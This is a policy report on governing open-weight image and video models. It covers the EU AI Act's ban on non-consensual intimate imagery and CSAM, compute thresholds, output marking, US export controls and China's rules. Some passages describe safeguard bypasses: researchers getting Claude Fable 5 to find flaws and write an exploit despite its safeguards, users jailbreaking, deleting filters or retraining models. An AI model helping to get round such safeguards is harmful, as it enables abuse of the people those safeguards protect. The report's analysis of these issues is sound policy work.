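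The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

| Rule | What it applies to | Does open-source release excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | General-purpose models | Yes, unless the model poses systemic risk |
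| Copyright policy | General-purpose models | No |
| Public summary of training data | General-purpose models | No |
| Testing and reducing systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | No |
| Ban on making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | Systems | No |
| Machine-readable marking of output | Systems that generate content | No |

### Which video models are general-purpose?

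Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*). A working paper had suggested a threshold of 10²² (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025).

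A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of data) the model processes in training. Processing each token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

Suppose a video model has 14 billion weights and trains once on each of 100 million five-second clips, with each clip represented by about 30,000 tokens. *D* is then 3 × 10¹², and training takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens within a clip, which could roughly double the total for clips this long. Either way, the model is above the threshold for a general-purpose model.

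Training a smaller model with 2 billion weights on 20 million such clips would take only about 7 × 10²¹ operations. That is below the threshold, so its developer would probably need neither a copyright policy nor a training-data summary. The model might still be able to make a recognisable fake of someone. The ban has no compute threshold, so it could apply to a website built on either model.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The larger invented model took at most a twentieth of that. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The threshold is more likely to cover the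 largest multimodal chatbots than a video generator small enough for hobbyists to run at home, so these duties will do little about most intimate images.

Compute also determines when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties. According to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Training an adapter for the larger invented model by showing it 2,000 clips would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/17,000 of the threshold. The test spares hobbyists from writing a copyright policy for every adapter, but it is unrelated to how much harm an adapter can do.

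### What open-source release excuses

A provider of an open-source general-purpose model doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it. CADE Project adds that the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not make money from it.

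These conditions exclude some well-known open-weight models. MiniMax's H3 fails because of the commercial and regional limits in its licence. Molmo 3 has a much better claim because its licence is permissive. Wan is again a harder case because of Alibaba's cloud business. A sensible test would be whether anyone has to pay to use the published files, since otherwise hardly any company could qualify.

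Excluding the EU in a licence may still help MiniMax, because under the 2025 guidelines a developer that clearly rules out distribution and use of its model in the EU can avoid being the model's provider there. A company that builds the model into a product for the EU anyway becomes the provider and takes on the duties. But if the only European users are individuals who downloaded the file, the authorities have nobody to pursue.

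Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy that includes a way to respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of the model's training data. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* explains that the Commission's template for this summary is compulsory. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Alibaba released Wan 2.2 in July 2025, so if it counts as a general-purpose model, outsiders may have to wait two years for its summary. Even then, the provider of an older model can state that some information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to supply, as long as it explains why.

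The training-data summary could make open video models somewhat more transparent. Their developers rarely explain how they filtered the training data, but the template calls for a general description of how they removed illegal content. That description doesn't have to cover lawful pornography, so a developer could complete the template without revealing how much of this material was in the training data.

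### What the ban covers

The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use directly to a deployer, or for the supplier's own use.

The ban on intimate imagery covers realistic pictures, video or sound that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Recital 12 limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. It excludes cartoons and realistic partial nudity that reveals none of these. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok showed people in bikinis or underwear, so much of that episode probably falls outside the ban. Minnesota's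 broader law might cover more of it.

The ban also doesn't apply to edits that leave the sexual activity and how much of the body is exposed unchanged, such as brightening an existing nude photograph. Making a more explicit version requires the person's consent to that particular generation or manipulation, not just to the original photograph.

A separate clause covers CSAM, regardless of consent or whether a victim is identifiable. It makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had lawful authority for what they did. Recital 13's examples are police work and testing whether a system complies with the ban. This exception could let researchers test safeguards directly instead of with harmless stand-ins, but only where national law allows it.

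A provider can break the ban by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. Under the Act, that purpose is determined from the provider's instructions, advertising and documentation. A provider that markets an app for undressing people in photographs still breaks the ban if it adds a line forbidding misuse. According to recital 12, an app for lawful adult images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

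A provider that had no such purpose can still break the ban if three things are all true:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. A user can get that outcome without "significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

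The word "reproducible" suggests that a one-off result is not enough. Recital 12's safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports. Lawmakers consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, but they don't specify an acceptable failure rate. A provider must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, such as rewording a request.

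A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for shoe adverts does not break the rule, even if it gets a nude picture by accident.

A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate at home is not a deployer under the Act, because this is a personal activity. Alexandersson (2026) claims in a Swedish digital-rights blog post, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, that the ban also covers private individuals, but the Act's definition of a deployer contradicts this. The teenager's case is therefore a matter for national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise some sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but it concerns fakes that are then made accessible to the public by their maker, so it may not cover one that stays on a phone.

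### Weights, apps, adapters and retrained models

The recitals on the ban mention open-source releases once and never mention weights or adapters. On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the ban applies. It will take comments until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation may still change. The draft supplements the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices. The Commission has said that those earlier guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

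| Case | Likely position under the Act's text | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bare weights of a general video model on a hosting site | Outside the ban, because they are a model | Whether weights published with ready-to-run code form a system |
| The same model as a web application | Inside the ban unless the safeguards are adequate | How often a filter may fail |
| An adapter made for undressing people | The purpose is forbidden | Whether an adapter is a system, and whether a free upload is commercial |
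| A filtered model that someone else retrains | The person who supplies the retrained version is responsible for it | Whether an hour of retraining is a "significant" modification |

A developer that releases only the weights of a general video model can argue that it has supplied a component rather than a system, and that courts should read a law with such high fines narrowly. However, the Act's open-source exemption doesn't extend to banned systems, and under recital 12 the steps a provider must take to correct misuse depend on how it released the system, "such as open-source releases". These passages would have little point if publishing open files could never count as supplying a system, though they could refer only to complete open-source programs, such as a face-swapping tool with its own user interface.

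The most natural reading is that the ban covers weights packaged with a working interface but not weights alone. Oddly, a developer could then avoid the ban by leaving out an interface that free programs already supply. Alexandersson also thinks it is not obvious that the ban covers distributing weights.

The ban is less likely to apply to a hosting site than to the developer. The person who uploads a system is normally the first to supply it, and the ban doesn't mention later suppliers, which the AI Act calls distributors. A site may still have to act on illegal files under the Digital Services Act, because the AI Act leaves that law's liability rules unchanged.

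The Act is clearest about web applications, because a model offered through a web page is a system, and whoever offers it under their own name is its provider. Recital 12 also suggests that providers who keep control of a system could monitor it for misuse. If the app produces a topless picture of a real person in response to a plain request, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the user has modified nothing. The tests of Hugging Face's image editors suggest that many popular applications would fail on this point.

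Many such applications are free hobby projects, which might not count as commercial activity. Under EU guidance on product law, that depends on the facts of each case, including how regularly someone supplies the product. A hobbyist who isn't acting commercially doesn't place the app on the market, and might not be putting it into service for others either, because private users aren't deployers. On a literal reading, a free tool that a hobbyist makes for private users could therefore escape the ban, which is hard to reconcile with the lawmakers' stated aim of protecting women and children.

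The purpose of an undressing adapter is usually obvious, so the dispute would be about whether an adapter is an AI system. Alexandersson says that anyone who makes an undressing adapter is the provider of a banned system, and that sharing it in the EU is illegal. This treats an adapter more strictly than a model's full weights, although an adapter contains less and does nothing without a base model.

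A court might accept this difference because the adapter's maker knows exactly which system it will complete, and whoever buys or downloads it only has to put the parts together. Otherwise a company could avoid the ban by selling a prohibited tool in separate parts. But a court could also decide that lawmakers should have mentioned components explicitly if they wanted to ban them, as the British bill on CSAM generators did. The final guidelines should address this case directly, since adapters are among the main ways people customise open models for abuse.

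Another problem is that an adapter that copies an actress's face has a lawful intended purpose if its maker describes it as suitable for costume dramas, regardless of what users do with it.

Before the final text, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, that responsibility should lie with whoever removes the safeguards, not with the base model's provider. The final text's reference to "significant technical modification" largely achieves this. Someone who retrains a model and sells access to a version that digitally undresses people becomes the provider of a new system.

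It is less clear what the original developer can rely on. A user can delete a filter by changing a line or two of code, so this is probably not a significant modification, and a developer whose only safeguard is a filter is at risk. Retraining sounds more significant, but it can be quick and cheap. If courts look at the effort involved, almost no open image model is safe from the ban, but if they look at whether the user changed the weights, a developer can rely on a safeguard that retraining easily removes.

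Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing image and video generation, which favours the second reading. But a ready-made adapter falls between the two, since it changes the weights while the user only clicks a button. If a developer's release counts as a system, the developer must also take reasonable corrective measures when it hears of a popular adapter for undressing people. It can't recall the weights, but it could publish a version of the model that is harder to adapt and ask hosting sites to remove the adapter.

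### Enforcement and fines

Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the ban. The AI Office, part of the Commission, handles systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. Under the amended Act, the Commission also handles systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission would therefore deal with Grok on X, while a national authority would deal with an unrelated company's app built on Wan.

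The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. The European Commission says that individuals and organisations can also enforce the ban directly in court, rather than relying entirely on national authorities.

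The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the ban, and €15 million or 3 per cent for breaking the marking duty. Large companies face the higher of each pair, and small and medium-sized ones the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The limits below are for two hypothetical companies.

| Rule | Large company with turnover of €2 billion | Small company with turnover of €5 million |
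|---|---|---|
| Ban on making NCII and CSAM | €140 million | €350,000 |
| Marking duty | €60 million | €150,000 |

The lower limits on fines keep a start-up from going bankrupt over one mistake, but they also help small businesses whose only product is fake nude images of people. An operator with high profit margins might treat a fine of 7 per cent of turnover as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the app would hurt it more, if the authority can find the operator. Alexandersson expects some users to move to models from anonymous developers abroad. The Act covers these developers if they supply the EU market, but an authority may never identify them.

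### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The technique must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied are exempt. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

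The duty to mark output covers open-source systems too, but like the ban, it applies to systems rather than models. A developer that publishes only weights can therefore argue that a company that builds an app with them has to add the mark. Complying may be much easier for that company if the model already marks its output. The words "technically feasible" probably protect a developer whose mark users later remove or erode by retraining the model, but they would hardly excuse one that never tried to add a mark.

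A voluntary code of practice helps providers show that they comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark. The draft called for developers of open-weight models to build marking into the weights during training, which would help app companies that use the models. Jarovsky lists the code as an official compliance resource, along with the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 and three studies of marking techniques.

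A separate rule in Article 50 requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. It covers broadcasters and political parties but not private individuals who make fakes at home. Marking also does little for victims of intimate images, because the images violate their privacy even when labelled "AI-generated".

### What the critics got, and what they didn't

AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but worried that it would make open-source developers responsible for every misuse of their work. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann pointed out that nobody can guarantee that users won't bypass a safeguard. They wanted the ban to cover only systems without adequate safeguards and wanted lawmakers to define consent precisely, and the final text does both.

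Lawmakers did not adopt a proposal to require any app that edits images, video or sound to obtain consent before depicting a real person, except for art and satire. Recital 12 expects consent checks only for systems intended for intimate material. The broader rule would also have covered bikini pictures and political fakes, but it would have required consent from everyone in a holiday photograph before someone could edit it.

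European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights groups, was far more critical after negotiators agreed the text in May. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with groups including AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International, recognises that the harm is severe but calls the ban rushed and potentially too broad. The groups fear that companies will filter too much, affecting sex workers, sexual-health information, security testing and consensual adult material. They say a provider should not be liable merely because someone can jailbreak or adapt a general-purpose system.

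In recitals 12 and 14, the lawmakers reply that the ban is closely tailored, since it applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented, and providers of general systems need only reasonable safeguards. The recitals also exempt medical images and virtual fitting rooms that expose no intimate parts or have consent. This largely answers the complaint about the wording, but not the one about how companies will behave, because the Act punishes providers for blocking too little but not for blocking too much. A company that risks a €35 million fine for a weak filter has good reason to refuse all nudity, including a breast-cancer charity's illustrations.

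EDRi also objects to the procedure, because lawmakers put the ban into a bill meant to simplify the rules when the Act already had a yearly review for adding new bans, with room for consultation. In recital 11, lawmakers justified this by saying that the spread of nudification tools had created an "urgent need" for an explicit ban. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the bill, told Kitson's outlet TechCentral.ie that victims had previously been left to seek a remedy after they found an image, and that "Now we are stopping it at source." The ban can do that to a commercial app, but people already have copies of open model files, and lawmakers left it to the Commission and the courts to decide whether the ban covers those files.

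## Can governments control the weights themselves?

The EU's ban on intimate fakes may not cover a file of weights on its own. To control the file directly, a government could require developers to get a licence before publishing it, restrict its export, or ban copies already posted. The United States and China matter most because their companies make most of the leading models. So far both have let developers publish weights, though officials in each country have reasons to reconsider.

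### US policy since 2024

NTIA's 2024 report considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* explains that restriction might keep dangerous models from criminals and rival states. But it could also slow safety research and push investment abroad, and the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to respond, without restricting weights for now.

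The report dealt with "dual-use foundation models", a class that started at 10 billion parameters. NTIA pointed out that people made AI-generated CSAM and NCII with much smaller image models, so a restriction on the larger class would not have covered those models. Size is a less reliable way to separate the two now that MiniMax's video model H3 has 33 billion parameters. But the definition also required a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, which a tool for faking intimate images would probably not have posed.

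The Trump administration went further towards openness. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* summarises the administration's plan as supporting open-source AI and, separately, safeguards against deepfakes. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release, and its deepfake safeguards mainly concerned fake evidence in court. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, recalled that policymakers had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Kratsios suggested the government opposed export controls on them.

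In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Officials told companies on 4 August that open-weight models were exempt for now but might be included later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The White House doesn't plan to publish the review framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Center for American Progress says the framework covers general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. A specialised video generator would therefore probably escape review even if officials dropped the exemption.

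MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to an industry campaign led by Nvidia and a trade group for smaller companies. Officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and in July Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open weights. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than on one frontier model. The signatories include Black Forest Labs, which makes image models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*).

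MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but wrong to win an exemption from testing. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, got into an outside company's systems during a security test. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from the same scrutiny just because Meta planned to publish its weights. If anything, the open version needs the review more, because Meta can't withdraw published weights if reviewers miss a fault, as it can with a hosted model.

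On 29 September, executives of six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. On 3 December, Reuters reported a 31 December deadline for the safety teams and auditors.

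The accord is voluntary, and the dangers it lists are hacking, biological threats and chemical threats. Mascellino mentions no separate terms for open models. The accord is hard to apply to them because a developer can't keep monitoring a model after releasing it openly.

In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They objected mainly to the models' Chinese origin rather than to the publication of weights. None of these federal policies appears to set separate release rules for image, video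 or voice models.

### What counts as an export

Under US rules, sending controlled software or technical data abroad electronically is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export (a "deemed export"). Information that anyone can get without restriction is usually exempt because it counts as "published". A licence can't keep public information from foreigners, and requiring one before publication raises free-speech problems.

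The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to the weights of some AI models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the rule excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A video model with 14 billion weights, trained with 2.5 × 10²³ operations, would use 1/400 of that amount. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule.

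*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open-source development outside export control. A company that kept its weights secret could have needed a licence to send them to one foreign customer, while a company that published equally capable weights for the whole world would not. The exclusion makes sense for weights that are already public, because a licence requirement can't undo their release, but it is harder to defend for a powerful model whose weights are still unpublished.

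Export controls on open models would also require developers to identify who was downloading the files. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that these identity checks would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Domestic misuse is an especially important concern for intimate images, since the abuser and the victim may attend the same school. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, also observes that export controls have been far less successful for digital goods than for physical ones.

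### The directive of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use the model, including the company's own employees in the United States. The directive also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners for defensive security work.

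According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. If these tests are right, the bypass added very little risk, though Anthropic stood to benefit from that result.

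The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the directive, as Axios confirms. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

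The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have it. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

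Whatever its legal merits, the directive took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. If the weights had been published, a letter to the company could not have disabled the copies on other people's computers.

The directive may also have made open models more attractive, because officials in Washington cannot switch off a model once a foreign hospital or bank has downloaded its weights. A July article in Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust among users abroad and reports that a Japanese laboratory advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

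### Where export controls could work

Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places where a few companies control something that many others need. The table lists five candidates and how useful each would be against a video generator small enough to run at home.

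| Possible chokepoint | What a government could control | Usefulness against a small video generator |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Which countries and companies can buy them | Low, because training needs relatively few |
| Cloud computing | Who can rent enough chips to train a model | Low, for the same reason |
| Unpublished weights | Transfers abroad, security against theft, and perhaps first publication | High, but only over developers within its reach |
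| Hosted access | Who can use the developer's service | High until the developer publishes the weights |
| Published weights | Copies on hosting sites and cloud services | Moderate against casual users, very low against people who already have the file |

Chip controls are a poor way to restrict video models. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. By a rough calculation, training the 14-billion-weight video model would take about 240 of these processors for a month, compared with about 96,000 for a model at the Diffusion Rule's threshold. Controls might slow a country's largest AI projects, but they can't plausibly keep 240 processors from every company that wants to make a video generator.

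Cloud companies can learn more about large projects than small ones. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, they were to ask whether certain foreign customers training a controlled model meant to export it, and either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to. These checks might catch a project that rents thousands of processors for months, but a small video project would look like ordinary business.

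A government has the best chance of controlling a model that could do serious harm before its weights are published, while only the developer has them. After publication, it has to rely on other companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

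### Banning a published model

MacCarthy wants the government to test both open and closed models and ban those that fail. The government would enforce the ban against sites that store the weights, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies that supply the computing power to run the models, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

MacCarthy quotes the technology reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a US ban would "only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", because everyone else would download the model abroad. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child abuse images, although some people ignore those laws. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies and users would find it much less attractive.

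MacCarthy has the better argument about very large models such as Kimi K3, which needs so much hardware that most users will rent it from a cloud company. But MacCarthy's claim that bad actors would need a site like Hugging Face or a cloud service isn't true of small video models. A person can download one from a foreign site and run it at home, and after CivitAI's ban, users readily uploaded saved copies elsewhere.

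A ban can be worthwhile even if some people ignore it. Suppose 10,000 people use a video model lawfully and 200 use it for abuse, and a ban makes 9,500 of the lawful users and 120 of the abusers stop using it. Lawful users are much more likely to obey, as Peng expects, but the ban still cuts the number of abusers from 200 to 80.

When a model is banned, most lawful users can easily switch to another that has passed the tests, if one exists. But abusers can switch too if an older model without safeguards is still free to download. A ban, like a delayed release, therefore does the most good against a model with a harmful ability that older models lack.

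The United States has banned foreign software before. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus programs to Americans or updating the copies they already had. Antivirus software quickly becomes less useful without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working.

Banning Chinese open models as a group would also disrupt many lawful users. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. In the same article, the computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. An August article in Just Security warns that restricting American open models instead could strengthen their Chinese rivals.

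Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. This could work for businesses, which want to avoid legal trouble. The unpopularity of Stable Diffusion 2.x among hobbyists suggests that it is less promising for image generators.

### Are weights speech?

Any American ban or licensing scheme would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents are the 1990s lawsuits over export controls on encryption software. In one, *Junger v. Daley*, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a strong enough reason.

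Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. In comments to NTIA, the Abundance Institute argued that weights still communicate information to a computer, and that people have a protected interest in publishing them. NTIA also cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies that there is a general First Amendment right to distribute them.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. These conclusions might be compatible, because restricting weights can also affect protected speech, such as what people write with the model. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because an official can suppress something before the public can judge it.

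Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. To stop a film, the censor had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. The censor could delay the film only briefly before that, and the court had to decide promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

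These rules would be harder to apply to a model than to a film. A censor can watch a film in an afternoon, while testing whether retraining makes a video model dangerous may take weeks. If the agency misses its deadline and the developer is then free to publish the weights, nobody can undo the release. A workable scheme might therefore cover only models above a stated level of danger, require the agency to publish its tests in advance and give it a few weeks to run them. The agency would then have to persuade a judge to allow any further delay.

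The June directive had almost none of these protections. It took effect immediately, set no end date and gave Anthropic no specific evidence. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a legally defined process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The secret review framework would also fail to meet those standards if officials used it to refuse permission. The Center for American Progress argues that the framework already works as licensing in practice.

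A narrow law would be easier to defend than a broad one. A ban on supplying adapters made for child sexual abuse material would affect very little lawful expression, but requiring a licence for every video model would also affect film-makers, satirists and researchers.

### China's open releases and regulated services

Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that "We must … encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for stronger risk awareness and for AI that is secure and controllable, though some observers took his remark about openness as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. The phrase about openness dates to a 2017 government plan, well before developers published the weights of today's large models.

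Open release has served China well. It shows off Chinese technology, attracts investors and talent to start-ups, and undercuts expensive American services. Chinese companies also have too few advanced chips to serve every user, so it helps if users run the models on their own machines. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the companies are following a commercial strategy in which they give away the weights and sell related products and services, so that customers come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

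China is much stricter with services that offer generated media to its public. Under rules in force since 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Services that edit faces or voices must remind users to tell the person whose face or voice it is and get their separate consent. The services don't have to verify that users did so, a common weakness of consent checks.

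Since September 2025, services must also put visible or audible labels on many kinds of generated content and add hidden labels to the file's metadata. Social networks must check for the hidden labels. The rules forbid people to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so. Their requirements for a developer that publishes only weights are less clear, because the main duties fall on whoever runs the service.

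In technical guidance issued in 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, told service providers that build on another company's model to choose one that regulators had registered. It also said a service should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. These targets are more precise than the EU's ban, which sets no acceptable failure rate, but much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) also warns that open release can spread a model's flaws to the products built on it and help criminals train malicious versions.

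A company in Shanghai that runs Wan as a public service therefore has to register and label its output, while a person in Ohio who downloads the same weights does not answer to any Chinese regulator. The Chinese government could close this gap by stopping companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk and have not yet decided how to balance openness against security.

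Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people online in China. A model that helped people hack Chinese targets would be more likely to trigger a crackdown. Fake intimate images of people abroad seem less likely to do so, though a scandal with many victims in China might.

### Lawful in one country, downloadable in all

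A single case of abuse can involve several legal systems. For example, a Chinese company might publish a video model that an American site hosts and someone in France uses to make a fake video of a woman in Brazil. French police can act against the person who made the video, and American authorities can pressure the site. Brazil can order social networks to remove the video, but it has little influence over the model's release. If releasing the model was legal in China, the developer may have broken no law that Brazil can enforce.

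A country can block a foreign hosting site, as China blocks Hugging Face. But the block also cuts off millions of lawful models, and people can get around it. Rules on publishing weights are therefore only as effective as those of the most permissive country with a capable developer. If nineteen of twenty such countries require a licence to publish and the twentieth doesn't, everyone can still download the model made there.

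MacCarthy proposes that the United States and China cooperate on narrow, technical risks. He would also require every model sold or used in America to pass the same safety checks, which would give China a commercial reason to negotiate. An agreement between the two countries could cover most of the largest models, since few companies elsewhere can afford to train them.

Image and video models are much cheaper to train, so an agreement would need more members. Stability AI is British, Black Forest Labs is German and Lightricks, which makes LTX-Video, is Israeli. Cooperation is probably easiest on child sexual abuse material, which most countries already outlaw. The United States and China already work together against some of the networks that distribute it, according to MacCarthy. They could start by sharing fingerprints of adapters made to generate this material and having hosting sites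 in both countries remove those adapters, without first agreeing on whether developers may publish general-purpose models.

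## Who should decide whether to publish the weights, and by what test?

The developer usually decides whether to publish a model's weights. A government could give part of that decision to an outside auditor, a regulator or a standards body. Each would know different things about the model and have different reasons to favour or oppose publication. Whoever decides needs a test, and two recent proposals describe one.

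### Four possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows | What it gains or loses from openness | How its errors get corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The training data, its own test results and its commercial plans | It may win users or lose paying customers, while other people suffer most of the harm | It can do better with the next model |
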